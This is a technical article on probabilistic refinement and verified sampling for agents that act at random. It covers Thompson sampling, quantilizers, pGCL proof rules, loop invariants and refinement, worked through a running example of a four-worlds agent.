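# Probabilistic refinement and verified sampling for agents that choose actions at random

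## Agents specified by a distribution, and what it means to implement one

Probabilistic refinement is a branch of program verification. It studies when a program that makes random choices correctly implements a specification containing probabilities. Verified sampling is the closely related task of proving that a sampler, a program that turns random bits into outcomes, produces those outcomes with the stated distribution. Both apply to artificial agents whose designers specify the probability of each action in each situation and leave each choice to chance. Code for such an agent is correct when it chooses actions with the specified probabilities, and proving this takes different tools from proving that a program returns the right answer.

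The basic object is the policy, which *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) defines as a function that maps a history, meaning everything the agent has done and observed so far, to a probability distribution over actions. A deterministic agent fits this definition because its distribution puts all the weight on one action. The survey *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) includes the classical result that in a finite environment with known dynamics, where the next state depends only on the current state and action, some deterministic policy is optimal. A designer therefore needs a further reason to randomize. Two influential reasons are that the agent does not yet know its environment and that the designer does not fully trust the agent's objective.

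### Randomizing to learn

The first reason comes from the pathologist William R. Thompson. *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another* (Thompson, 1933) defended using data, "however meagre", to guide action that cannot wait for more. For a choice between two treatments, Thompson preferred shifting gradually toward the one that seemed better to treating them alike up to some point and then dropping the loser entirely. *On the Theory of Apportionment* (Thompson, 1935) restated the rule, which assigns treatment 1 with probability P, where P is the probability, on the evidence so far, that treatment 1 is the better one. With Q = 1 − P, the chance of wrongly assigning treatment 1 is PQ, as is the chance of wrongly assigning treatment 2, so the total risk is 2PQ.

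The modern form of the rule, Thompson sampling, works with any set of hypotheses. The agent conditions a prior distribution over the hypotheses on its observations to get a posterior. It then draws one hypothesis from the posterior and takes the action that is best if that hypothesis is true. The agent therefore chooses each action with exactly the posterior probability that the action is best.

*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) shows why this helps. Suppose an agent has tried actions 1 and 2 a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and action 3 five times, with two successes. A greedy agent, which always takes the action with the highest estimated success rate, will probably keep choosing action 1 and never find out whether action 3 is better. An agent that sometimes picks an action uniformly at random will explore action 2 as often as action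 3, wasting trials because action 2 is almost certainly worse than action 1. Thompson sampling takes actions 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18.

The hypotheses can also be whole environments, in which case the method is called posterior sampling. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013) credits the idea to Strens. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one complete model of the environment, computes the best policy for that model and follows it until the episode ends. Leike and colleagues drop the episodes. Their agent follows the policy for the sampled environment long enough to cover nearly all the discounted reward, then draws again.

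Researchers usually judge such agents by their regret, the expected reward lost compared with always taking the best action. Many theorems bound regret. *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes* (Sellke and Valiant, 2026) instead proves that, for independent options, Thompson sampling makes at most twice as many wrong choices in expectation as any other policy. All of these results assume that the agent chooses actions with exactly the probabilities its policy specifies.

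### Randomizing to limit optimization

The second reason is that fully maximizing an incomplete objective can cause harm that the objective doesn't count. Jessica Taylor gave this reason in a paper for a 2016 workshop, while she was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. MIRI's announcement of the paper, *New paper*, gives the example of an agent tasked with making money on the stock market, whose utility function has no term for market crashes. If the strategy with the highest expected utility happens to cause a crash, a maximizer will choose it.

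Taylor's alternative is the quantilizer. Its designer picks a fraction q and a base distribution over actions that seems acceptably safe, such as one that weights actions by how likely a human would be to take them. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility and draws at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution. With a hundred equally likely base actions and q = 0.1, each of the ten best gets probability 1/10. When actions tie at the cut-off, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to their weight in the base distribution.

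The safety argument here, including Taylor's theorem that the expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, depends on choosing the action at random. A program that always took the best of the ten actions would still choose from the top tenth, but it would be a maximizer.

### Specification, implementation and refinement

For ordinary programs, a specification states what a program must achieve and may leave some matters open. An implementation is a program that runs, and it is correct if it refines the specification. In *Abstraction and refinement in probabilistic systems*, McIver and Morgan say that one program refines another when it has every property of interest that the other has. In this setting, a specification can itself be a more abstract program.

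Suppose a specification requires a routine to search a list and return a position where a given name appears. If the name appears at positions 4 and 9, a routine that always returns 4 refines the specification, and so does one that always returns 9. A routine that returns 7 is wrong, and a single run on that list proves it. Refinement also carries over to larger programs, so someone who has verified a large system using only the specification of the search can put in any correct routine without redoing the proof.

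### The four-worlds agent

A small example shows what changes when the specification is a distribution. An agent considers four equally likely worlds, numbered 0 to 3. Action 1 is better in worlds 0 and 1, and action 2 is better in worlds 2 and 3. An observation then rules out world 3. The three remaining worlds each have probability 1/3, and action 1 is better in two of them, so Thompson sampling must take action 1 with probability 2/3 and action 2 with probability 1/3.

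The program has only fair coin flips to work with, which McIver and Morgan regard as the usual situation in practice. Their method for choosing uniformly among N alternatives draws enough bits to cover at least N numbers and starts again if the result is too large. For three worlds that comes to this:

```
repeat
    draw two fair bits, b1 and b2
    world := 2*b1 + b2
until world is not 3
if world is 0 or 1, take action 1
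otherwise take action 2
```

Each pass succeeds with probability 3/4, so the program uses 8/3 bits on average. There is no upper limit on how many bits it may use, and no exact program could have one. If a program used at most m fair bits, the probability of every outcome would be a whole number divided by 2^m, and 2/3 cannot be written that way.

Thompson built a sampler of this sort from a cardboard box and ball bearings. He dulled some of the balls with copper sulphate and called those black and the others white, with white standing for treatment 1 and black for treatment 2. To choose a treatment, he shuffled the balls, let them line up along one side of the box, and counted from the left. The first colour to reach its quota determined the treatment. The box started with one ball of each colour and both quotas at one, so the leftmost ball decided. Each trial of a treatment added a ball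 of its colour, and each failure also raised that colour's quota by one. After one trial, a success with treatment 1, the box holds two white balls and one black, and both quotas are still one. The leftmost ball is therefore white with probability 2/3.

### What a run can show

A single run can't confirm that a program is correct, and it can refute the program outright only if it produces an action that the specification never allows. Suppose the four-worlds program runs once and takes action 1. The correct program does this with probability 2/3, but a faulty program that always takes action 1 would do it too. Had the run ended in action 2, it would have ruled out that fault, but the program could still give action 2 a positive probability other than the correct 1/3.

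More runs make the check more precise, but only slowly. Telling a probability of 2/3 from one of 3/4, with about a one-in-twenty chance of error either way, takes roughly 320 independent runs. Telling 2/3 from a value one thousandth away takes about 2.4 million. Thompson's results show how much the counts can vary. In four experiments of 40 trials each, with treatment 1 set always to fail and treatment 2 to fail half the time, his box chose treatment 1 5, 9, 7 and 5 times. A policy also has a separate distribution for every history, and an agent at work may meet any particular history only once, so there is often only a single action to check that distribution against.

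A program's reward does not show whether it implements the specified distribution. Suppose the four-worlds agent receives a reward of 1 for the better action and 0 otherwise. On this one decision, Thompson sampling is wrong with probability 4/9, which is Thompson's 2PQ with P = 2/3. The faulty program that always takes action 1 is wrong with probability 1/3, so a test that scored programs by their reward on this decision would rank it higher. Randomizing can increase reward only over a series of decisions, through what the agent learns.

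Ordinary refinement also fails here, but for a different reason. If the specification only lists the permitted outputs, "take action 1 or action 2", then a program that always takes action 1 refines it, just as the search routine that always returned 4 refined its specification. The designer never meant to allow this. The specification must instead require action 1 with probability at least 2/3 and action 2 with probability at least 1/3. These lower bounds add up to 1, so a program that meets both must choose actions with exactly the intended distribution. McIver and Morgan make the same observation about a uniform choice among N values.

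### Three places for an error

Three layers separate the designer's intention from the agent's action: the mathematical policy, the algorithm that computes it, and the code with its source of random bits. An error in any layer can change the action probabilities, and a proof about one layer may not apply to the others.

An error in the policy is a mistake in the distribution the designer specifies, so a flawless implementation reproduces it. If the designer of the four-worlds agent forgets to use the observation, the policy gives action 1 probability 1/2, and so does the implementation. The same applies to a bad prior or to a badly chosen base distribution for a quantilizer, an approach that MIRI says depends strongly on that distribution. The treatment of ties is also part of the specification. Sellke and Valiant count the lowest-numbered of several equally good options as the best, so playing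 any other is a mistake by definition.

At the level of the algorithm, the policy is right but the procedure for carrying it out is wrong or approximate. To avoid the retry loop, a programmer might take the two-bit number modulo 3. The number 3 then becomes world 0, which gives world 0 probability 1/2 and action 1 probability 3/4. Russo and colleagues warn of a subtler mistake, sampling a plausible outcome for each action instead of a plausible success rate. In their three-action example, this would give action 2 a probability above 0.09, when it should have almost none. Some approximation is deliberate. When the posterior has no convenient formula, the 2013 paper on posterior sampling suggests drawing from it approximately, with a method such as Metropolis–Hastings, a random walk whose long-run distribution is the posterior.

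An algorithm can also be correct before anyone has proved it. Thompson extended his box to more than two treatments, with one kind of ball for each, but admitted that he could not state that its odds matched each treatment's probability of being the best. The odds do match. Shuffling is equivalent to giving every ball an independent random position between 0 and 1. If all failure rates are equally likely beforehand, as Thompson assumed, the position of the ball that fills a treatment's quota has the posterior distribution of that treatment's failure rate. The treatment that fills its quota first therefore has the lowest sampled failure rate, and choosing it is Thompson sampling.

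If each random bit is independently 1 with probability p, the four-worlds program takes action 1 with probability 1/(1 + p). This is 2/3 for fair bits and 5/8 when p is 0.6, so a moderate bias causes a moderate error. Dependence between the bits can cause a much larger one. If the first bit is fair and the second always copies it, each bit is still fair on its own, but the only pairs that occur are 00 and 11. The program rejects 11, so the agent takes action 1 every time.

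The bits are also assumed to be independent of things outside the agent's sampling, and this assumption can fail without changing the odds. Leike and colleagues assume that the agent's sampling is independent of everything else, and Sellke and Valiant require its private randomness to be independent of the hidden facts about the options. If the four-worlds agent plays against an opponent whose program starts from the same random seed, action 1 still comes up in two runs out of three, as specified, but the opponent knows in advance which runs those will be.

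## 1981–1996: programs as transformers of expected values

A logic must be able to express probabilities to prove that a program meets the four-worlds specification, which requires action 1 with probability at least 2/3 and action 2 with probability at least 1/3. Most later work builds on a logic developed between 1981 and 1996. Dexter Kozen first replaced true-or-false assertions with numbers, and a group at Oxford then restored nondeterministic choice, which specifications need in order to leave decisions open.

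### From true-or-false to average value

In the 1970s, Edsger Dijkstra developed a method for ordinary programs that works backwards from a postcondition, which should be true when the program ends. The method computes the weakest precondition, which describes exactly the starting states from which the program is certain to end with the postcondition true. A program therefore acts as a function from postconditions to weakest preconditions. This doesn't help with the four-worlds agent, because no starting state makes action 1 certain. The weakest precondition of "the action is 1" is therefore false everywhere, as it would be even for a program that took action 1 with probability 0.99.

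In 1981 Kozen treated a program as an operator that takes the distribution over memory states before a run and returns the distribution afterwards. *Semantics of Probabilistic Programming*, by Dahlqvist, Silva and Kozen, presents this view for beginners. In 1985 Kozen gave a logic that works backwards through a program, like Dijkstra's, but uses real-valued functions of the state instead of conditions. Researchers call such a function an expectation, although it is not itself an average. It assigns a non-negative number to every state, and the program determines the average of that number over the final states. An ordinary condition becomes the function that is 1 where the condition is true and 0 where it is false, so its average is the probability that the condition holds. A table in Panangaden's *Probabilistic Languages and Semantics* (2015) summarizes the change: random variables replace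 predicates, distributions replace states, and integration replaces the test of whether a state satisfies a predicate.

Kozen's logic left out one part of Dijkstra's language, the demonic choice C ⊓ D, which leaves open whether program C or program D runs. This operator makes it possible to write specifications that allow more than one result. For the search routine of the previous section, a specification that allows position 4 or position 9 is the program "return 4 ⊓ return 9". McIver and Morgan, in *Abstraction, Refinement and Proof for Probabilistic Systems*, argue that the early probabilistic logics gave up too much by replacing this operator with a random choice. Without demonic choice, those logics could not express a specification that was less definite than its implementation, and so provided no method for developing a specification into an implementation.

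*Probabilistic Predicate Transformers* (Morgan, McIver and Seidel, 1996) combined probabilistic and nondeterministic choice in one logic. An earlier report on which Morgan and McIver worked with colleagues (1995) had linked two independent constructions, Claire Jones's, based on predicates, and Jifeng He's, based on relations between states and distributions. The resulting language is pGCL, the probabilistic guarded command language.

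### The rules of pGCL

The expression wp(C, f) denotes the average final value of f that program C guarantees, as a function of the starting state. The function f is called the post-expectation and wp(C, f) the pre-expectation. In the rules below, C [p] D runs C with probability p and D otherwise. The rules follow McIver and Morgan's presentation, except that the conditional and the loop are written as in the more recent *Aiming Low Is Harder* (Hark, Kaminski and colleagues, 2019).

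| Program | wp(program, f) | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| x := E | f with E in place of x | The value afterwards is the value f has once x equals E. |
| C; D | wp(C, wp(D, f)) | Work back through D first, then through C. |
| if G then C else D | wp(C, f) where G is true, wp(D, f) where it is false | Use the branch that will run. |
| C [p] D | p·wp(C, f) + (1 − p)·wp(D, f) | Take the weighted average of the branches. |
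| C ⊓ D | the smaller of wp(C, f) and wp(D, f) | Count only on the worse branch. |
| while G do C | the least X that equals wp(C, X) where G is true and f where it is false | Another pass leads back to the same problem, and an endless run is worth 0. |

McIver and Morgan combine the two kinds of choice in an example of a coin that is within one percentage point of fair. They specify it as a demonic choice between a coin with a 0.49 chance of heads and a coin with a 0.51 chance. The guaranteed probability of heads is the minimum, 0.49, and the same is true of tails. These guarantees add up to 0.98 because the coin that is worst for heads is best for tails. In a program without demonic choice that always terminates, they would add up to exactly 1.

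McIver and Morgan prefer the looser specification because no physical coin is perfectly fair, so nothing could implement a specification that required one. A proof about the four-worlds program that assumes fair bits has the same problem: its reasoning is exact, but real hardware produces bits that are only approximately fair.

### The four-worlds agent, calculated

In pGCL a loop tests its condition at the start, so the four-worlds program first sets the world to 3 to make sure that the loop runs:

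```
world := 3
while world = 3 do
    b1 := 0 [1/2] b1 := 1
    b2 := 0 [1/2] b2 := 1
    world := 2*b1 + b2
if world ≤ 1 then action := 1 else action := 2
```

The post-expectation is 1 if the action is 1 and 0 if the action is 2. The calculation starts at the last line. By the conditional and assignment rules, the value just before that line is 1 in worlds 0 and 1, and 0 in the others.

The loop comes next. Let X(w) be its pre-expectation when the current world is w. The loop stops at once in worlds 0, 1 and 2, so X(0) = X(1) = 1 and X(2) = 0. The only unknown is X(3), which is the value of running the body and then facing the loop again. Working back through the body gives

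```
after both bits are known:    X(2*b1 + b2)
before the second bit:        1/2·X(2*b1) + 1/2·X(2*b1 + 1)
before the first bit:         1/4·(X(0) + X(1) + X(2) + X(3))
```

If x stands for X(3), the last line is (1 + 1 + 0 + x)/4, so the loop rule requires x = 1/2 + x/4. The only solution is x = 2/3. The first line of the program sets the world to 3, so 2/3 is also the pre-expectation of the whole program, from any starting state.

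The same steps for action 2 give y = 1/4 + y/4, so y = 1/3. The program therefore meets both lower bounds in the specification. This calculation gives exact values, which the method in the previous section could only estimate from thousands or millions of runs.

The rule uses the least solution, which can also be approached by starting from 0 and applying the equation repeatedly. This gives 0, 1/2, 5/8, 21/32, 85/128, rising towards 2/3. Counting from 0, the nth number is the probability that the program leaves the loop within n passes and then takes action 1. The choice of the least solution matters when the equation has several. If a fault fixed both bits at 1, the equation would be x = x, which every number satisfies. The least solution, 0, is correct because the program would never act.

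Other faults also visibly change the equation. If each bit is independently 1 with probability p, then x = (1 − p) + p²x, which gives the 1/(1 + p) of the previous section. If the second bit copies the first, its line becomes b2 := b1 and the equation becomes x = 1/2 + x/2, so x = 1. The two bits are independent in the proof only because the program text contains two separate random choices. The calculation does not check that the machine's random source behaves like that text.

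### Bounding a loop with an invariant

The four-worlds loop continues from only one state, so it gives one equation in one unknown. Most loops continue from far more states. Hark and colleagues note that the least solution is in general not computable, and a proof must then bound it instead. To find a bound, one guesses a function I of the state and tests it on one pass through the loop. Φ(I) denotes the function that equals f where the loop stops and wp(body, I) where it continues.

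If Φ(I) ≤ I in every state, then the true pre-expectation is at most I, by a principle called Park induction. In the four-worlds loop, a guess of u for world 3 satisfies this condition when 1/2 + u/4 ≤ u, or equivalently u ≥ 2/3. So 0.7 passes as an upper bound on the probability of action 1, and 0.6 fails.

One guess can cover infinitely many states. McIver and Morgan give a program that answers "yes" with any chosen probability p, using only fair flips:

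```
r := p
while a fair flip gives heads do
    r := 2*r
    if r > 1 then r := r − 1
answer yes if r > 1/2, otherwise no
```

The right guess for the probability of "yes" is r. If r is at most 1/2, stopping gives "no" and continuing doubles r, so the average is 0/2 + 2r/2 = r. If r is above 1/2, stopping gives "yes" and continuing changes r to 2r − 1, so the average is 1/2 + (2r − 1)/2 = r. One pass therefore leaves the guess unchanged for every r, and this invariant proves that the probability of "yes" is at most p, for all values of p at once. With p = 2/3 and "yes" standing for action 1, this is another sampler for the four-worlds agent, and it uses two flips on average instead of 8/3.

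An agent's specification needs lower bounds as well as upper bounds, because a program that never takes any action satisfies "action 1 with probability at most 2/3" and "action 2 with probability at most 1/3". The obvious test for a lower bound, I ≤ Φ(I), is unsound. For example, if a loop does nothing for as long as the world is 3, one pass leaves any guess unchanged, so the guess that action 1 has probability 1 passes the test, although the program never acts. Hark and colleagues explain that applying Φ repeatedly to such a guess leads up to a solution of the loop equation, but not necessarily the least one.

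Morgan (1996), in *Proof rules for probabilistic loops*, gave a condition that repairs the test for functions with values between 0 and 1. In every state, the invariant must not exceed the probability that the loop terminates from there. A counterexample that Morgan credits to McIver shows why checking only the starting state would be too weak. A variable n starts at 0, and one fair coin flip changes it either to −1, where the loop stops, or to 1, where it runs forever. Let I be 1/2 at n = 0, 1 at n = 1 and 0 at n = −1. One pass preserves I on average, and at the start I equals the probability of termination, 1/2. But I is 0 in the only state where the loop can stop, so its average final value is 0. This invariant fails Morgan's condition at n = 1, where I is 1 but the probability of termination is 0.

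If a loop terminates with probability 1 from every state, the condition holds for every invariant between 0 and 1. The lower bounds for both samplers above follow directly. In a program with no demonic choice, a lower bound on one action also follows from an upper bound on the other. If the program terminates with probability 1, an upper bound of 1/3 on the probability of action 2 implies a lower bound of 2/3 on the probability of action 1.

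Lower bounds need more care when the quantity has no upper limit, such as a running total of reward. Suppose a number starts at 1, moves up or down by 1 with equal probability, and stops at 0. Each step preserves its average, but the walk reaches 0 with probability 1, so the average final value is 0 and the starting value 1 is not a lower bound on it. Hark and colleagues give side conditions for such cases, drawn from the optional stopping theorem, which states when a fair game stays fair for a player who may quit at a random time. *Lower Bounds for Possibly Divergent Probabilistic Programs* (2023) presents a later rule that also gives useful lower bounds for loops that may run forever, including a random walk on a three-dimensional grid.

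Finding an invariant is usually harder than checking one with these rules. Gretz (2015), in *Semantics and Loop Invariant Synthesis for Probabilistic Programs*, built Prinsys, a tool that searches for invariants matching a user's template. Checking is easier to mechanize. Cock (2014), in *Theory Loops*, states the invariant rules for the proof assistant Isabelle, software that checks every step of a proof.

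### Termination with probability 1

A program terminates almost surely if it ends with probability 1. The four-worlds program does, although it would run forever if both bits came up 1 on every pass. The usual proof of termination uses a variant, a whole number that is bounded below and decreases on every pass. No such number exists here, since a pass can end in the state in which it began.

Morgan's rule for probabilistic loops requires a whole-number variant that stays between fixed limits while the loop runs. On each pass, the variant must fall with at least some fixed probability p > 0, but it may rise otherwise. For the four-worlds loop, the variant can be 1 in world 3 and 0 elsewhere. It falls with probability 3/4 on each pass, so the loop terminates with probability 1.

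The rule works because an unbroken run of falls must end the loop. If the limits are L and H, that run takes at most H − L passes and has probability at least p to the power H − L, from any state the loop can reach. Morgan combines this bound with a zero-one law due to Hart, Sharir and Pnueli, by which escape from a set of states is certain if the chance of eventually escaping is at least some fixed positive number from every state in the set. For programs with finitely many states, Morgan proves that the rule is also complete, so every loop that terminates almost surely has a suitable variant, such as the smallest number of passes within which the loop has any chance of ending.

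The word "fixed" is needed because a loop can have a positive chance of stopping on every pass and still run forever with positive probability. Suppose a loop stops on its first pass with probability 1/4, on its second with probability 1/9 if it gets that far, then 1/16, and so on. It runs forever with probability 1/2.

The upper limit on the variant is more restrictive. The random walk that stops at 0 terminates almost surely, but it can first move arbitrarily far away, so its distance from 0 has no upper limit and cannot serve as the variant. *A New Proof Rule for Almost-Sure Termination* (McIver, Morgan and colleagues, 2017) handles such loops by letting both the size and the probability of the decrease depend on the current state. The rule also covers loops with demonic choice.

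Almost-sure termination does not limit how long a program takes. The four-worlds program needs 4/3 passes on average, but the random walk has an infinite average running time even though it ends with probability 1. An agent that must act by a deadline therefore needs a separate bound on its running time.

### Who makes the open choices

McIver and Morgan explain the meaning of pGCL through a board game. The squares are program states. Each square holds one or more face-down cards, and each card lists possible next squares with their probabilities. The player picks a card, then rolls a die to choose a square from its list. The game ends at a square without cards, and the player keeps the money on it. Picking a card represents demonic choice, rolling the die represents probabilistic choice, and the money represents the post-expectation. The pre-expectation is the average winnings the player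 can count on however unlucky the choice of cards, where a game that never ends pays nothing.

This game is a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential decisions under uncertainty. It has states, a set of options in each state, and a probability distribution over next states for each option. A scheduler is a rule that picks the options. Gretz proved that running a pGCL program as a Markov decision process gives the same values as McIver and Morgan's rules, so wp(C, f) is the lowest average value of f that any scheduler can produce. Results from each field can therefore be used in the other. When a program has finitely many states and numerical probabilities, a model checker such as Prism can check its properties automatically. Invariants remain useful for programs like the r sampler above, where the probability is a parameter.

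Suppose the four-worlds agent has an unreliable source of bits, where the probability of a 1 can lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6 and can change from flip to flip. In pGCL, each flip becomes a demonic choice between the two extremes, which a scheduler resolves. A first bit of 0 leads to action 1, so the worst scheduler for action 1 gives a 0 its lowest probability, 0.4. After a first bit of 1, a 0 leads to action 2 and another 1 leads to a retry, so the scheduler also gives the retry its lowest probability, 0.4. The probability x of action 1 then satisfies x = 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4x, so x = 10/19, or about 0.53. If the probability of a 1 were always 0.6, x would be 5/8. The worst scheduler for action 2 makes the opposite choices, so the guaranteed probability of action 2 is 4/19, or about 0.21.

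In each case the scheduler makes the same choice whenever the same situation recurs. Morgan proves that for any one post-expectation, some fixed way of resolving the choices in the loop body attains the minimum. But the worst scheduler can differ between post-expectations, as it does here for the two actions.

Whether to calculate the minimum depends on who makes the unresolved choices. In reinforcement learning, the options in a Markov decision process are normally the agent's own actions, and the scheduler is its policy. The minimum is then the value of the worst policy the agent could follow, which is useful to a designer who wants a safety bound that holds whatever the agent learns to do. The reward of an agent that chooses well is calculated with the maximum instead, which McIver and Morgan call angelic choice. Neither the minimum nor the maximum represents a choice that the agent must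 make at random. If the four-worlds program ended with "action := 1 ⊓ action := 2", the guaranteed probability of each action would be 0, so the program has to express the agent's randomization as probabilistic choice.

When the environment makes the open choices, the minimum is guaranteed in every environment the program text allows. McIver and Morgan illustrate this with the Monty Hall game. The prize is placed demonically behind one of three curtains, and the contestant points to a curtain at random. The host then opens another curtain that does not hide the prize, and the contestant may switch. The rules give a contestant who switches a 2/3 probability of winning, and one who doesn't a 1/3 probability. Both figures hold wherever the prize is, because the contestant's first choice is random.

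They also depend on the prize being placed before the contestant chooses. In pGCL a demonic choice can depend on everything in the current state, including the results of earlier random draws, but not on later draws. Suppose an opponent tries to guess the four-worlds agent's action. If the guess comes before the draw in the program, the opponent's best guess is action 1, and the agent still escapes with probability 1/3. If the guess comes after the draw, the guaranteed probability of escape is 0, even if the real opponent cannot see the draw. A sound model of the previous section's opponent, who shares the agent's random seed, must place the draw before the guess.

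## 1996–2012: refinement when a specification mixes chance and open choices

The rules of pGCL give guarantees about one program at a time. Refinement compares two programs, so that a designer can prove guarantees about a short specification and then rely on them for the code. McIver and Morgan define a program Q as a refinement of a program P, written P ⊑ Q, when

```
wp(P, f) ≤ wp(Q, f)   for every expectation f and every starting state
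```

Q also guarantees any average value that P guarantees. Code that refines the four-worlds specification must therefore take action 1 with probability at least 2/3 and action 2 with probability at least 1/3, and must keep every other lower bound that follows from the specification.

The definition covers all expectations because comparing probabilities alone is not enough. Suppose an agent has three actions, A, B and C, and consider these two programs:

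```
P:   A ⊓ (B [1/2] C)
Q:   (A ⊓ B) [1/2] (A ⊓ C)
```

The open choice comes before the coin flip in P and after it in Q. Both programs guarantee the same probability for every set of actions. Each guarantees "A or B" with probability 1/2, for example, and neither guarantees any single action. But if A succeeds half the time, B always and C never, P guarantees success with probability 1/2, whichever way the open choice goes. Q guarantees only 1/4, because the worst choices are A over B on one side of the coin and C over A on the other. Replacing P with Q would therefore weaken what a larger program guarantees. This difference doesn't appear when comparing the probabilities of sets of actions, but it does appear in the expectation that gives A, B and C the values 1/2, 1 and 0. This is why McIver and Morgan consider general expectations necessary if refinement is to carry over to larger programs.

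### Specifications as sets of distributions

The same relation has a geometrical form, based on a model from *Probabilistic models for the guarded command language* (He, Seidel and McIver, 1997). In this model, a program maps each starting state to a set of distributions over final states. If the program always terminates and has no demonic choice, each set has one member. A demonic choice between two branches produces a set that contains the distributions of both branches and every mixture of them, so the set is convex.

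The mixtures belong there because flipping a coin and then running the same program C on either result is equivalent to running C alone. If C is "action 1 ⊓ action 2", an implementer could take action 1 on heads and action 2 on tails, so C must already allow a fair random choice between them. The same argument with biased coins gives every other mixture. Cock (2025), in *pGCL for Isabelle*, proves that C [p] C equals C and that any probabilistic choice between two programs refines the demonic choice between them.

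With two actions, the probability of action 1 determines the distribution, so a convex set of distributions is an interval. The four-worlds program with fair bits gives the single point 2/3. With the unreliable bits of the previous section, it chooses action 1 with probability at least 10/19 and action 2 with probability at least 4/19, so its interval runs from 10/19 to 15/19. The program "action 1 ⊓ action 2" gives the interval from 0 to 1.

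Refining a program means choosing a subset of its distributions. The guarantee wp(P, f) is the lowest average of f over P's set, so removing distributions cannot lower it. The converse, that any program Q preserving all of P's guarantees refines P, requires P's set to be convex. If Q allows a distribution d outside that set, a flat boundary separates d from the set. Some function f then has a lower average at d than anywhere in P's set, so Q breaks P's guarantee for f, and f is a counterexample to the refinement. Gonzalia and McIver's *Automating refinement checking in probabilistic system design* describes a tool that turns refinement checking into a problem for a linear arithmetic solver and generates counterexamples when a proposed refinement fails.

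Programs that may run forever need one more closure rule. Suppose the four-worlds program enters an endless loop after two failed passes. It takes action 1 with probability 5/8, takes action 2 with probability 5/16, and never acts with probability 1/16. Since the logic assigns an endless run the value 0, any other behaviour would be at least as good. The program's set of distributions therefore also contains every distribution that reassigns some or all of that 1/16 to actions. The correct program refines this one, and so does a program that takes action 1 whenever both passes fail, and therefore takes it with probability 11/16.

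### The healthiness conditions

A function from expectations to expectations can describe a program only if it satisfies certain healthiness conditions, a term Dijkstra used for ordinary programs. In the table, k is a non-negative number, and a ⊖ k means a − k, or 0 if a − k is negative.

| Condition | Formula | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | if f ≤ g, then wp(C, f) ≤ wp(C, g) | Higher final values cannot lower the guarantee. |
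| Feasibility | wp(C, f) ≤ the upper bound of f | No program guarantees more than the best outcome. |
| Scaling | wp(C, k·f) = k·wp(C, f) | Changing the unit of value changes nothing else. |
| Sub-additivity | wp(C, f) + wp(C, g) ≤ wp(C, f + g) | One worst case for the sum is no worse than two separate worst cases. |
| Subtraction | wp(C, f) ⊖ k ≤ wp(C, f ⊖ k) | Lowering every value by k costs the guarantee at most k. |

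Hurd, McIver and Morgan (2005), in *Probabilistic guarded commands mechanized in HOL*, combine scaling, sub-additivity and subtraction into a single inequality called sublinearity:

```
a·wp(C, f) + b·wp(C, g) ⊖ k  ≤  wp(C, a·f + b·g ⊖ k)
```

(Most mathematicians would call this direction of the inequality superadditive.) Morgan and colleagues linked the conditions to the model of sets of distributions. The conditions characterize the programs of that model, so someone proving a property can use any of the conditions at any step without knowing the program's code.

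Setting a, b and k to 1 in the sublinearity rule gives a way to combine guarantees. If an agent's action is safe with probability at least 0.95 and useful with probability at least 0.9, then it is both with probability at least 0.95 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.85, even if safety and usefulness are not independent. In an ordinary program, where each property is certain, this reduces to the familiar rule that both hold together.

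McIver and Morgan use sub-additivity to verify their uniform sampler, the method behind the four-worlds program, in two steps. For three worlds, they first prove that the inner stage, which draws two bits, produces each of the numbers 0 to 3 with probability at least 1/4. Sub-additivity then implies that the average of any f after this stage is at least the plain average of its four values. The proof of the outer loop uses only this second bound, so any routine that meets the four lower bounds can replace the two coin flips without a new proof of the loop.

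### An exact specification leaves no latitude

Refinement normally allows an implementer to improve on a specification. This is impossible when the specification is a single distribution. In terms of sets, a set with one member has no smaller non-empty subset. The expectation rules give a proof that does not mention sets. Let P be a program that always terminates and has no demonic choice, let Q refine P, and let f be any expectation with upper bound b. From any starting state:

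```
b  =  wp(P, b)                       P always terminates
   =  wp(P, f) + wp(P, b − f)        P has no demonic choice
   ≤  wp(Q, f) + wp(Q, b − f)        Q refines P
   ≤  wp(Q, b)                       sub-additivity
   ≤  b                              feasibility
```

The chain begins and ends with b, so every step is an equality. Q's values for f and b − f are each at least P's, and they have the same sum as P's, so wp(Q, f) = wp(P, f). This holds for every f, so P and Q have the same distribution. The four-worlds agent was an earlier example of this, since its two lower bounds add up to 1 and so fix the distribution.

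Cock proves the theorem in Isabelle by contradiction, using the same pair of functions. Cock calls such programs deterministic, even though they may flip coins, and maximal in the refinement order, because nothing lies strictly above them. Both assumptions about P are necessary. *Theory Transformers* explains that demonic choice and endless runs can each make the guaranteed probabilities of the outcomes add up to less than 1, which leaves room for a refinement to raise them. Termination with probability 1 is sufficient, because it is equivalent to certain termination in this model.

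By the theorem, refinement is a strong test for an agent that acts at random, because it covers even properties that nobody thought to check. A programmer can still change how the agent computes its choice. For example, the four-worlds program and the r sampler of the previous section, started with p = 2/3, refine each other, although they use different numbers of flips on average.

The same strictness rejects some harmless programs. If each bit is 1 with probability 0.5001 instead of 0.5, the four-worlds program no longer refines its specification, although the probability of action 1 changes by less than 0.0001. A program with a fixed limit on its number of fair bits cannot refine the specification either, because it cannot produce a probability of exactly 2/3.

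### Writing the tolerance into the specification

A designer who can accept small errors must therefore specify a set of acceptable probabilities. For example, Hurd and colleagues consider a program that should behave correctly with probability at least 0.95. They specify correct behaviour with probability 0.95 and, otherwise, a demonic choice between correct and incorrect behaviour. The probability of correct behaviour can be anything from 0.95 to 1.

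The four-worlds agent could have this specification:

```
with probability 0.66    action := 1
with probability 0.33    action := 2
with probability 0.01    action := 1 ⊓ action := 2
```

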